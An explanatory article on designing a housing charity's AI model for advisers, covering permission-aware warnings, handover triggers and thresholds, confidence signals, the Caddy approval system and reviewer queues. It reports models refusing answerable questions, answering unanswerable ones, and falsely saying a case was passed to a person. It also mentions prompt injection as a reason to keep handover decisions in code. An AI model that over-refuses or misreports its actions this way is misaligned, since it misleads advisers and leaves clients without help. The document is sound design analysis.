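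$$P(\text{plan}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{\pi}{\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi$ is 1% and there are no false warnings, a warning makes her certain. If the false-warning rate $f$ is 10%, a warning raises her estimate to about 9%, nine times what it was. She learns nothing only if $f=1$, when every answer carries a warning, but then an honest adviser learns nothing from it either. Any warning that helps her identify which answers to distrust must therefore reveal something about the documents she can't see.

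The charity can still choose what to reveal. The simplest option is to put the same notice on every answer: "This answer uses only documents you may read, and other documents might change it." The notice reveals nothing about any particular document, but people will soon stop reading it, and they can't use it to tell the eviction answer from the hundreds that are fine.

The software can give more useful warnings using only the documents the adviser is permitted to see. It might point out that the eviction guidance is over a year old, or that it refers to a memo she can't open. She can already see both facts, so the warning reveals nothing new. The date is a crude signal, though, because if someone had reviewed the guidance in February, a month before the memo, it would look recent.

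Some documents are confidential in their contents but not in their existence. Everyone at the charity may know that managers receive memos on referrals, while almost nobody should know that a redundancy plan exists. The charity could record this separately. Let $K(u)$ be the documents whose existence user $u$ may know about, which includes everything in $R(u)$. The assistant could then mention documents in

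$$K(u)\setminus R(u)$$

and stay silent about the rest. It should decide which ones to mention by comparing the question with titles that the user may see. If it searched the restricted text instead, she could discover what a memo discusses by trying different questions until the warning appeared. This gives advisers a specific warning where one is safe, but someone has to maintain another set of permissions, and a careless title such as "Replacing our law firm" would undo the protection.

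Handing over a question can reveal as much as a warning. If the assistant sends questions to a manager only when they touch restricted documents, the adviser can infer from a handover that such a document exists. The decision to hand over should therefore depend only on her question and the passages she may read. For example, the charity might send every question about referrals after an eviction notice to a senior caseworker, whether or not a hidden memo exists. The caseworker could consult the memo and tell the adviser to refer her client today, without mentioning the dispute with the firm.

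The better solution for the eviction memo is to change the documents. The charity needs to keep its plans for the law firm private but wants every adviser to follow the new referral rule, so whoever wrote the memo should have put the rule in the open guidance and left the rest restricted. The charity could require this whenever a restricted document changes an instruction that other people must follow. Source owners can best enforce the requirement because they already review who may read each source.

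Owners will miss some cases, and the software can help find them without telling the adviser anything. Once a month, a separate process could search the restricted memos using past questions and report to each memo's owner how many closely matching questions came from people who can't open it. An owner who learned that 40 questions from advisers had closely matched the eviction memo would have good reason to check the open guidance. The process would have to run outside the assistant and report only counts, because a list of who had asked about evictions and redundancies would itself be sensitive.

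## Choosing which questions go to a person

Even if every document were correct, the charity would want a person to handle some questions. Suppose a landlord has changed the locks and a client has nowhere to sleep tonight. Her adviser needs a senior caseworker, because a mistake could leave the client on the street. Another adviser asks whether the hardship fund covers a client who rents from her brother. The guidance barely addresses this, so the assistant may well get it wrong, but the mistake would only waste a form.

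The lockout needs a person because a wrong answer would be costly, and the question about the brother because a wrong answer is likely. Software can recognise a costly subject from the question alone, before the model writes anything. To judge how likely an answer is to be wrong, it needs some measure of confidence in that answer. The charity can therefore use fixed triggers for costly subjects and a confidence threshold for everything else. (All its figures, including the costs, are invented.)

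### Fixed triggers and what they miss

A fixed trigger is a rule in ordinary code that hands every question with a certain feature to a person. *How to Build an AI Support Agent* (Tech With RJ, 2026) describes such a system, which a software engineer built in a 24-hour competition to answer support requests for HackerRank, Claude and Visa. Before a model drafts any text, the code decides whether to hand the request over, send a stock refusal or allow a draft. Sensitive requests include a stolen card, an appeal against a test score and a demand to delete personal data.

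The engineer doesn't let the model choose which questions go to a person, partly because of prompt injection. An update to the model can also change its choices overnight, and a model that both decides and answers tends to answer. The system came ninth out of 1,349 entrants, but the article doesn't measure how many sensitive requests it missed. *DeclineCraft* (2026) provides better evidence that models answer too readily. After one search, models declined on average 56.4% of the questions they should have declined, and only 46.4% when they could search repeatedly.

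The charity might start with four triggers, each of which will miss some cases and catch others needlessly.

| Trigger | A case it misses | A case it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: the word "eviction" | "The bailiffs are coming" | "When is the eviction training day?" |
| Deadline: a date within seven days | "Her hearing is straight after the bank holiday" | "Is the office open on Thursday?" |
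| Danger: words such as "violent" or "kill" | "She won't go home while he's there" | "Can she kill the direct debit?" |
| A request for a person | An adviser who doesn't realise that the answer is doubtful | "Who is the person in charge of repairs?" |

Suppose 500 questions a month contain the word "eviction" and 100 of them need a caseworker. Another 50 need one but don't use the word. A trigger on that word then catches two-thirds of the questions that need a caseworker, and four in five of its handovers are unnecessary. Adding "bailiff" and "possession order" would catch more of the missed questions, along with more routine ones.

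Asking the adviser is often more reliable than guessing from the wording of the question. A tick box for "hearing or deadline in the next seven days" catches a date described only as "after the bank holiday", as long as the adviser knows about it. The software should also check the whole conversation, because a follow-up such as "And if she's pregnant?" contains none of the words on any list. A model can flag signs of danger that the list misses, but it should only be able to add handovers, not cancel them.

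A missed case looks like any other question in the log. To estimate how many there are, someone has to read a random sample of the questions that set off no trigger.

### The cost threshold

For the remaining questions, let $p$ be the probability that the draft answer is correct, $c$ the cost of a review and $w$ the cost of a wrong answer. Sending the draft has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, while handing it over costs $c$. Sending is cheaper when

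$$(1-p)w<c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{c}{w}$$

A review costs the charity £6 of a senior caseworker's time. If a mistake would waste £60 of work, the threshold is $1-6/60=0.90$. If it would cost a client £1,200, the threshold is $1-6/1{,}200=0.995$. For a draft with a 95% chance of being right, the expected cost of a mistake is £3 in the £60 case, so the software should send it without review. In the £1,200 case the expected cost is £60, so a senior caseworker should review the draft first.

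If a mistake costs less than a review, the threshold falls below zero and handover is never worthwhile. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, therefore requires the cost of rejecting a case to lie between the cost of a correct prediction and the cost of an error.

The formula is a form of Chow's reject rule, named after Chow, who wrote *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow (1957) had already assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct results in a paper on machines that read characters. Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

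The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer makes mistakes, review is worth less and the threshold is lower. The formula also assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated, so that answers scored 90% are right 90% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in the scores shifts the threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

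Scores that are too high do far more harm when mistakes are expensive. If the charity's scores are five points too high, the software in the £60 case sends answers with only an 85% chance of being right, whose expected cost is £9, compared with £6 for a review. In the £1,200 case, it sends answers with a 94.5% chance of being right, whose expected cost is £66.

High thresholds are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that answers above the 0.995 threshold are right at least 99.5% of the time, the charity would have to check about 600 of them and find no errors. It would have to repeat this for each high-stakes subject and whenever the model changed. This is a practical reason to use fixed triggers for high-stakes subjects and keep the threshold for subjects where the charity can tolerate mistakes while it learns.

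### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The similarity score of the best passage is the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the search has already calculated it. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested this signal with 11 search methods on 28 sets of questions. They counted a search as a success if it found at least one relevant passage. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a signal scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

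The top score reached an AUROC of about 0.75 with two of the methods when matching the topic was enough. On questions that needed logical reasoning, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.61. A passage about a tenant's first rent warning will score highly for a question about a second warning, even if a different rule applies.

The gap between the best score and a lower one, such as the 25th, works better. If one passage scores well above the others, the search has probably found the information needed. If 25 passages score about the same, it may have found only the general topic. On the reasoning questions, measures based on the spread of scores raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 for most neural search methods, with no extra computation.

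Another signal is whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question, though the answering model shouldn't be the one to check. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered.

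Their alternative, RINSE, reads the question and passages before any model writes an answer. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any of them offers an answer, and it uses a small language model to judge the passages together. In pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence, RINSE scored the sufficient evidence higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds per question, which is fast enough to run on every question.

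Chen and colleagues also show that such a check can score well because the test is easy. Counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written the unanswerable questions to suit the passage. A supplier's demonstration using unrelated questions is therefore weak evidence that a check will catch unanswerable questions that are on topic.

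A check can also compare a finished answer with its passages. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) presents one that labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. On the paper's own test, the check scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. But on a different collection of unsafe answers, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o, so the charity would have to compare checks on its own questions.

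Agreement among repeated answers needs no separate checking model. The software asks the same question $n$ times, counts the most common answer $f$ times, and uses

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{f}{n}$$

If eight of ten runs give "14 days", the agreement is 0.8. The software has to group answers by meaning so that "two weeks" counts as "14 days".

Retrieved passages make this signal less reliable. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five conditions a sensible measure of uncertainty should meet. For example, the measured uncertainty should fall if a passage confirms the answer the model would have given without it, and rise if the passage contradicts an answer the model sticks to. No existing method met all five. One likely difficulty is that every run uses the same passages, so a misleading one can produce the same wrong answer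 ten times.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) varies the search and the retrieved documents between runs. An answer that stays the same across different searches deserves more trust, though it can still be wrong if every document the user is allowed to read is out of date.

The simplest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, a study separate from the survey of protection methods, measured how well it matches accuracy. They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

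$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The error averaged more than 0.4, the gap between claiming 90% confidence and being right 50% of the time. In a closer study of two models, confidence stayed about the same when the researchers added passages that contradicted the right one, and rose when they added irrelevant passages. The researchers tested only four small open models, so larger ones may do better.

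A confidence score can separate good answers from bad ones and still be badly calibrated. In *AB-RAG* (2026), one model's high-confidence answers on a trivia test exactly matched the reference answer 57.6% of the time, and its low-confidence answers never did. The score is useful for deciding which answers to review first, but a charity that took "high confidence" to mean a 90% chance of being correct would send far too many wrong answers, even allowing for correct answers that exact matching rejected for their wording.

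To turn a score into a probability, people have to grade past answers and record how often the answers in each score range were right. Software can also use graded answers to combine several signals, as Joren and colleagues did with logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to graded examples. Adding their sufficiency label to the confidence score raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy by over 10% on one set of questions, at the strictest settings. On a harder set, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time, the label made no difference.

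### Risk and coverage

A team can compare signals by drawing a risk-coverage curve. For a threshold $\tau$, let $A_\tau$ be the set of questions that the software answers automatically out of $N$ questions. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{|A_\tau|}{N},\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\text{wrong answers in }A_\tau}{|A_\tau|}$$

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence signal is good, also lowers risk. In Qiu and colleagues' test, risk fell from 25.9% to 16.4% when the system answered only the 30% of questions it was most confident about. They counted an answer as unsafe when the passages didn't support it, so their risk figures measure grounding rather than correctness.

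Holdcroft and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B answer 1,384 reasoning questions with each of the 11 search methods and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The table converts their accuracy figures into risk. The last column uses the charity's invented costs of £6 per review and £60 per mistake.

| Coverage | Risk, using the top score | Risk, using the score gap | Average cost per question, using the score gap |
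|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 25.9% | £6.95 |
| 25% | 34.4% | 29.0% | £8.85 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 31.2% | £12.36 |
| 100% | 36.5% | 36.5% | £21.90 |

The top score is nearly useless here. Using it to hand over 90% of the questions lowers the risk among the rest by only 2.3 percentage points. The gap works better but still leaves about a quarter of the automatic answers wrong.

The cost column comes from a formula that doesn't need calibrated scores. If the coverage is $\kappa$ and the risk at that coverage is $r(\kappa)$, the average cost per question is

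$$\kappa\,r(\kappa)\,w+(1-\kappa)\,c$$

The charity can calculate this from a graded sample and choose the cheapest coverage. For these difficult questions, every level of coverage in the table costs more than reviewing everything, which costs £6.

The curve is easy to misread because risk is an average over all the automatic answers, whereas the 0.90 threshold applies to each answer separately. The gap signal gives 71.0% accuracy at 25% coverage and 68.8% at 50%, so only 66.6% of the answers added between those two points are right, and this is the figure to compare with the threshold.

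### What conformal methods guarantee

Instead of a single answer, a conformal method produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The charity could build one from 99 past questions whose right answers it knows:

1. For each question, the software runs the assistant several times and gives the right answer a strangeness score, which is the share of runs that did *not* produce it.
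2. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, it keeps every candidate answer whose strangeness is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old scores. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. If the set contains only "14 days", the software could send that answer. If it contains both "14 days" and "28 days", a person should decide.

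The 90% is an average over all questions, so the method could do better on questions about opening hours and much worse on those about evictions. The charity also can't assume that 90% of its single-answer sets are right. The guarantee depends on future questions resembling past ones, and a new housing law or an update to the assistant could invalidate it within a day. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that many uncertainty methods assume independent cases from a single source, which generally doesn't hold for systems that work through many connected steps.

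Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, avoid this assumption by asking whether help would improve the answer, instead of whether the model is unsure. The two can differ, since a model may be unsure about something that no caseworker knows either. The error they control is the share of cases in which help would have mattered but the system acted alone:

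$$P(\text{no handover}\mid\text{help would have improved the answer})$$

The charity can find out whether help would have mattered only when a person checks. The method therefore hands over a small random sample of the questions it would otherwise answer alone. If it samples 2% of them, each sampled question where help mattered counts as 50 when the software adjusts its threshold. In tests on four kinds of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method asked for help far less often than the model did when left to decide, and missed no more of the cases where help mattered. The guarantee covers the long-run share, so it provides little assurance about any one week. Someone also still has to judge whether the help improved the answer.

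### What models do when they make the choice

A simpler approach is to tell a model the costs and let it decide when to hand over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this in April 2026 with eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions in five tasks: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, which of two films someone would prefer, and whom a self-driving car should save in a crash.

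Each model received a case with a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a high credit score. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case over. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hints and estimated the accuracy at which each model handed over half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold. They left the car dilemmas out of the calculation.

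The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, so both acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. It was 81% for the larger Qwen model, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so by this estimate they would hand over more than half of their predictions even if every one were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. These thresholds are crude because they come from fitting a straight line, and some models' behaviour wasn't linear.

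The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how its handover rate changed when they removed the hints. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the model appeared overconfident. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but this average hid estimates that were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

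The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision carried four times the penalty of a handover. With those penalties, a model should hand over when its chance of deciding correctly is below 75%. The researchers counted how often each model followed this threshold.

| Instructions and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
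| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs by itself improved GPT-5-mini by 11.1 points and had almost no effect on Qwen, although according to the paper's introduction it has no effect. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of a handover. It then chose correctly in 100% of cases in almost every test, including the film task, which was not in its training. But the training did not teach it to recognise when it was wrong. Without the hints, it made up an accuracy figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time, and between 48% and 68% of the time when an error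 cost four times as much as a handover.

All five tasks were choices between two options, whereas answers about documents can be partly right and come with no hint about their accuracy, so the charity can learn little about its own assistant from the exact thresholds. But if models vary this much on simple choices, the charity has good reason to do the cost comparison in ordinary code and to retest the assistant's confidence scores whenever it changes models.

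### Using the length of a model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning can also help decide which questions to hand over. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) handed over the questions on which a model reasoned longest. They used 500 of the hardest questions from a mathematics test and assumed that a human expert would answer instantly and perfectly.

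Handing over 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest from 3% to about 1%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% with 20% handed over, and most of the gain came from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve. The Qwen result is based on roughly ten errors. This signal also probably works better for mathematics questions with a single numerical answer than it would for questions about housing policy.

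The researchers also tried to save time by putting a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. It could answer a question itself, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to the expert. When the faster model handled 60% of the questions itself, the DeepSeek system was 36.5% quicker and 45.8% cheaper to run, but its average accuracy across handover rates from 0% to 20% fell from 96% to 91%. The time saved was less than they expected because the reasoning model received mostly hard questions, which took it longer. For the charity, the time saved would not justify the loss of accuracy, since a few seconds are trivial compared with the wait for a caseworker.

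### A rule for the charity

The charity could combine triggers and a threshold like this:

1. Software checks the whole conversation for a lockout, an eviction or a court case, a deadline within seven days, a sign of danger or a request for a person. Any of these sends the question to a senior caseworker.
2. For every other question, the assistant drafts an answer. The software gives it a score based on the gap between search results, a check of the evidence and the agreement among repeated answers.
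3. The software looks up how often past answers with similar scores were right. It sends the draft if that figure is above 0.90 and hands it over otherwise.
4. It also picks 2% of the drafts it was about to send, at random, and hands those over.

In a hypothetical month, the triggers catch 900 of the 10,000 questions. The other 9,100 fall into three groups, and a mistake in any of them costs £60.

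| Score | Questions | Past answers that were right | Expected cost of sending each draft | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 98% | £1.20 | Send |
| Middle | 1,500 | 93% | £4.20 | Send |
| Low | 600 | 80% | £12.00 | Hand over |

Adding 170 random reviews brings the total to 1,670, a handover rate of 16.7%. These reviews would cost £10,020 in total. If the caseworkers don't have time for that many, the charity will have to narrow its triggers or accept a lower threshold.

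The rule deliberately lets some errors through. About 105 of the middle group's answers are wrong, which costs £6,300, but reviewing the whole group would cost £9,000. This decision depends on the 93% estimate. If it came from 200 graded answers, the true figure could plausibly be from 89% to 96%, so the group might belong below the threshold. With 600, the range narrows to 91% to 95%.

An adviser who asks only for the hardship fund's deadline doesn't set off any trigger. The search finds a close match, the outdated note answers the question fully, and every repeated run gives 28 days. The draft gets a high score, and the software sends it. If 50 advisers ask this in a month, the random reviews have about a 64% chance of including at least one of the answers, which a caseworker who knows the new deadline could then correct.

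## Passing a case to a person

The charity's rule hands over about one question in six. A caseworker might then approve a draft or take over the conversation. Some assistants only display another service's phone number, so no caseworker hears about the case. (The charity and all its figures remain invented.)

### Approval, takeover and referral

With approval, the software holds every draft until a reviewer releases it, so the organisation can promise that a person has seen each answer before it is sent. The reviewer may not read the answers closely, though, and she has to spend time on routine questions about office hours as well as on evictions.

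With takeover, the software selects conversations for a person to answer. This suits the lockout, because a senior caseworker can question the adviser, ring the landlord and deal with problems the adviser never mentioned. Takeover doesn't help with conversations that the triggers and threshold miss.

In a referral, the assistant displays a phone number or a link, and the conversation ends. If a client is locked out at nine in the evening and the number belongs to an office that closed at five, the log still shows a completed referral.

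| Form | What the organisation can promise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every answer | A person saw the answer before the asker did | The reviewer misses a mistake |
| Takeover of selected conversations | A person decides the answer in every selected case | The software doesn't select a case that needed a person |
| Referral | The asker saw the details of another service | The service is closed, full or unsuitable |

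An organisation can also give the question first to a person, who can use the assistant to help answer it. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, where a central team of experts answers policy questions from regional officers. The experts tried an assistant on old questions, then used it for two weeks on new ones. It couldn't answer questions that depended on local circumstances, but it could find the relevant parts of the national guidance for an expert who knew those circumstances. dxw, the digital agency that worked on the project, gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. The arrangement would still suit the charity's most serious cases, because the caseworker would get the sources quickly and form her own view.

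### Caddy

Caddy is a working example of approval. Citizens Advice Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, a charity in Greater Manchester, developed it with the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports a March 2025 talk about Caddy by the charity's Stuart Pearson.

An adviser helping a client types a question into the office's usual chat program. Caddy searches trusted guidance from GOV.UK and Citizens Advice and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor then approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the project's user guide, the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it. Otherwise she sees the supervisor's comments. She then explains the advice to the client, who never uses the software.

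SCVO's *Building Caddy* describes an event where someone asked Pearson whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money would be better spent on training. He called the check a crucial safeguard in work where accuracy is essential. The check also has a regulatory purpose. Organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice in Britain, and Pearson maintains that Caddy doesn't itself give advice, because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates every response.

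DSIT's *Caddy*, a summary from the government's science and technology department, reports initial results from a randomised controlled trial:

- Supervisors could pass on 80% of Caddy's responses without revising them.
- Caddy produced a response, and a supervisor checked and returned it, in about four minutes.
- Advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice.
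- They were also 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

The summary doesn't give the number of advisers, how the trial assigned them to groups or who judged whether problems were resolved. It also omits the starting rate, so "1.5 times" could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, which may or may not be the same trial. The school reports a 50% drop in response times, from ten minutes to four, but that is a 60% drop.

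Citizens Advice built Caddy because supervisors were scarce, but every question still needs a supervisor, even at four minutes an answer. If the charity's caseworkers approved answers to all 500 questions a day at that speed, the work would take them a combined 33 hours a day.

Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice was exploring this for experienced advisers. Self-approval would shorten the queue, but an adviser often asks because she doesn't know the answer. dxw's condition for using such an assistant is that people can recognise inaccurate answers. An experienced adviser at the housing charity could check that the hardship fund note gives 28 days, but she could reject the answer only if she knew about the trustees' decision. Self-approval would also need a new explanation of how immigration answers meet the accreditation rules.

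Citizens Advice also hoped to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, and perhaps later a chatbot for clients. Those plans would abandon two of the project's founding principles, that a supervisor reviews every response and that clients always speak to a person. Stored answers also go out of date, so software would have to link each one to its source passages and withdraw it whenever a source changed.

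### What an approval shows

Supervisors approved 80% of responses, and Stanford Law School treats those responses as correct. An approval shows that a particular person saw the answer at a particular time and let it through. The supervisor may have checked every line or relied on the same outdated note as the model.

A rejection doesn't prove that a draft was wrong, either. The supervisor may have found it too long or wanted to add something about the client. Suppose supervisors approve 80 of 100 drafts. If four of the approved drafts are wrong and eight of the rejected ones are right, 84 drafts were correct. If 15 of the approved drafts are wrong and two of the rejected ones are right, only 67 were correct, though the approval rate is still 80%.

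Approved drafts aren't always unrevised either, because a supervisor can approve a draft and attach extra context. If that context contains the exception that decides the case, the draft was incomplete. An organisation that uses approvals to measure its assistant should record edits and comments separately, and have someone else grade a sample of drafts against the current rules without seeing the supervisor's decision. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

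### What the reviewer needs

On Tuesday, the adviser asked about the hardship fund for a client with a court hearing on Thursday. If the senior caseworker received only the question "What is the application deadline?", she wouldn't know about the hearing and might just reply with a date. A useful case file has five parts.

- *The question*, in the adviser's own words. A summary by the model could leave out the hearing.
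- *The conversation*, including earlier questions and answers. The adviser may already have acted on something the assistant told her.
- *The passages* that the model received, with their titles and dates. The caseworker needs all of them, because one that the draft ignored may contradict it.
- *The reason for handover*, such as "court hearing within seven days" or "search results too close together". It directs her to the hearing in one case and to the evidence in the other.
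- *The asker's permissions* at the time of the question. Without them, the caseworker can't tell which facts she may include in her reply.

The file also saves the asker from starting again. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a guide by the customer-service software company Unless, recommends checking whether the person who answers can see what the customer has already said. The company's own product gives staff the context and a draft to edit.

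### Reviewers with too much or too little access

A case file joins two people who may have different permissions. Let $u$ be the asker and $r$ the reviewer. The reviewer could disclose anything in

$$R(r)\setminus R(u)$$

which is the material that she may read and the asker may not. The permission filter controlled what went into the draft, but it has no control over what she types.

Suppose a caseworker with access to the restricted eviction memo receives an adviser's question about when to refer a client. She corrects the draft and, trying to help, adds, "The firm has cut its hours and we may replace it." She should have sent only the new referral rule.

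The review screen can make this mistake less likely. By default, it should show the caseworker only what the adviser may read and put anything else in a separate, marked panel. If she opens the panel, the software can prompt her to confirm before she sends the reply. A text-matching check would miss a paraphrase, so the charity also needs a rule about who may release restricted facts. The software needs to record who may read the released answer before caching it.

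A reviewer with narrower access than the team a draft is written for may be unable to check all of it. Suppose a draft for the North team relies on a client's file, and the case goes to a caseworker in the South team who can't open that file. She can check the grammar and the general rule, but not whether the client had a grant last year. If the software shows her the passage anyway, it discloses part of the file to someone without permission to read it.

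Let $C$ be the set of documents used in the draft and in the earlier conversation. The software should send the case only to a reviewer for whom

$$C\subseteq R(r)$$

If no such reviewer is available, the charity could give another reviewer temporary access to those documents and record who allowed it and when it ends. She shouldn't approve an answer she can't check. The condition guarantees only that she can read the evidence behind the draft. She may need wider access to find a document that contradicts the draft.

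Caddy's published descriptions mention guidance and training materials rather than client files, so its supervisors probably face little of this. However, any supervisor can add other supervisors, so an organisation that copied this permission would have to trust each reviewer to choose who else may approve answers.

### How many reviewers the charity needs

Suppose the charity narrows its triggers a little and the handover rate falls to 15%. With 500 questions a working day and 12 minutes for each case, the work comes to

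$$500\times0.15\times\frac{12}{60}=15\text{ hours a day}$$

At £30 an hour, 12 minutes costs the £6 that the charity assumed when it set its threshold. A caseworker with her own clients might spare five hours a day. For $m$ reviewers, the share of review time that the cases take up is

$$\rho=\frac{15}{5m}=\frac{3}{m}$$

Three people would be busy all the time, so they could never catch up after a delay. If one were ill, 25 cases a day would go unanswered. If the average case took 14 minutes instead of 12, the team would fall about 11 cases further behind every day.

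Four people would be busy 75% of the time. The spare quarter is useful because cases don't arrive evenly. A formula that the Danish engineer Agner Erlang devised for telephone exchanges shows how much they would still queue. Suppose that all four work the same five hours, that 15 cases an hour arrive at random, and that review times vary randomly around 12 minutes. The cases then keep an average of $a=15\times0.2=3$ reviewers busy, and the chance that a new case has to wait is

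$$P_{\text{wait}}=\frac{\dfrac{a^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^m}{m!}\cdot\frac{m}{m-a}}$$

With $a=3$ and $m=4$, $P_{\text{wait}}$ is about 51%. The average wait is $P_{\text{wait}}\times12/(m-a)$, or about six minutes. A fifth reviewer would cut it to about a minute and a half.

Permissions can undo much of this. If two reviewers may read only the North team's files and the other two only the South's, the charity has two queues of two people instead of one queue of four. The reviewers are still busy 75% of the time, but the average wait rises from 6 minutes to 15 because a North case can wait while a South reviewer is free.

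The average also doesn't show the backlog that can build up on busy mornings. If 30 cases an hour arrive during the first two hours of Monday, the four reviewers can finish only 20 an hour. By the end, 20 cases are waiting, and the last of them will wait an hour. A change in the threshold has a similar effect, since a handover rate of 20% would take up all four people's time. The charity should calculate the review hours a change would require before it changes a trigger.

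### Urgent cases and closed hours

A client locked out of her home shouldn't wait behind a question about a form. If her case goes to the front of the queue and all four reviewers are busy, one of them will be free in about three minutes on average. Moving urgent cases to the front works only if there are few of them. In the hypothetical month, triggers produced 900 of the 1,670 handovers, so if the charity treated every trigger as urgent, more than half of the handovers would go to the front. The charity could reserve the front for people who are in danger now, have nowhere to sleep tonight, or have a hearing or deadline before the end of the next working day.

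No ordering of the queue helps when the office is closed. If an adviser on an evening helpline asks a question at 7 p.m. on Friday and the reviewers return at 9 a.m. on Monday, the case will wait 62 hours. The assistant should state when a person will next look at it. For the lockout, it should also display the council's out-of-hours number, since a service that is open that night is more useful than a place in the queue, and alert an on-call caseworker if the charity has one.

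Cases that arrive over a weekend also delay those that arrive on Monday. Thirty weekend cases would take six hours of work, so all four reviewers would spend an hour and a half on them before starting Monday's.

### Abandoned queues and transfers that never happened

Workload figures can improve when people give up waiting. Suppose the charity has three reviewers and one person in five leaves the queue. The reviewers then handle 60 cases a day and are busy 80% of the time, which looks comfortable, but 15 people a day leave without an answer.

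Customer-service companies often measure how many conversations never reach an employee. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a customer who closes the chat in frustration can count as a success by this measure. The same criticism comes from Unless, which adds that a company can raise the figure by making the route to a person harder to find. The charity should count abandoned cases separately and contact those people, starting with the urgent ones.

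A transfer can also fail before anyone waits. A model can write "I've passed this to a senior caseworker" when no case exists, because writing the sentence and creating the case are separate operations. The adviser then stops looking for help. To prevent this, ordinary software should control both the transfer and the message about it:

1. The software creates the case in the review queue and waits for a case number.
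2. When it has the number, it displays a fixed confirmation with the number and the expected wait.
3. If it gets no number, it tells the adviser that the transfer failed and displays a phone number.
4. If no reviewer opens an urgent case within ten minutes, it alerts the duty manager.

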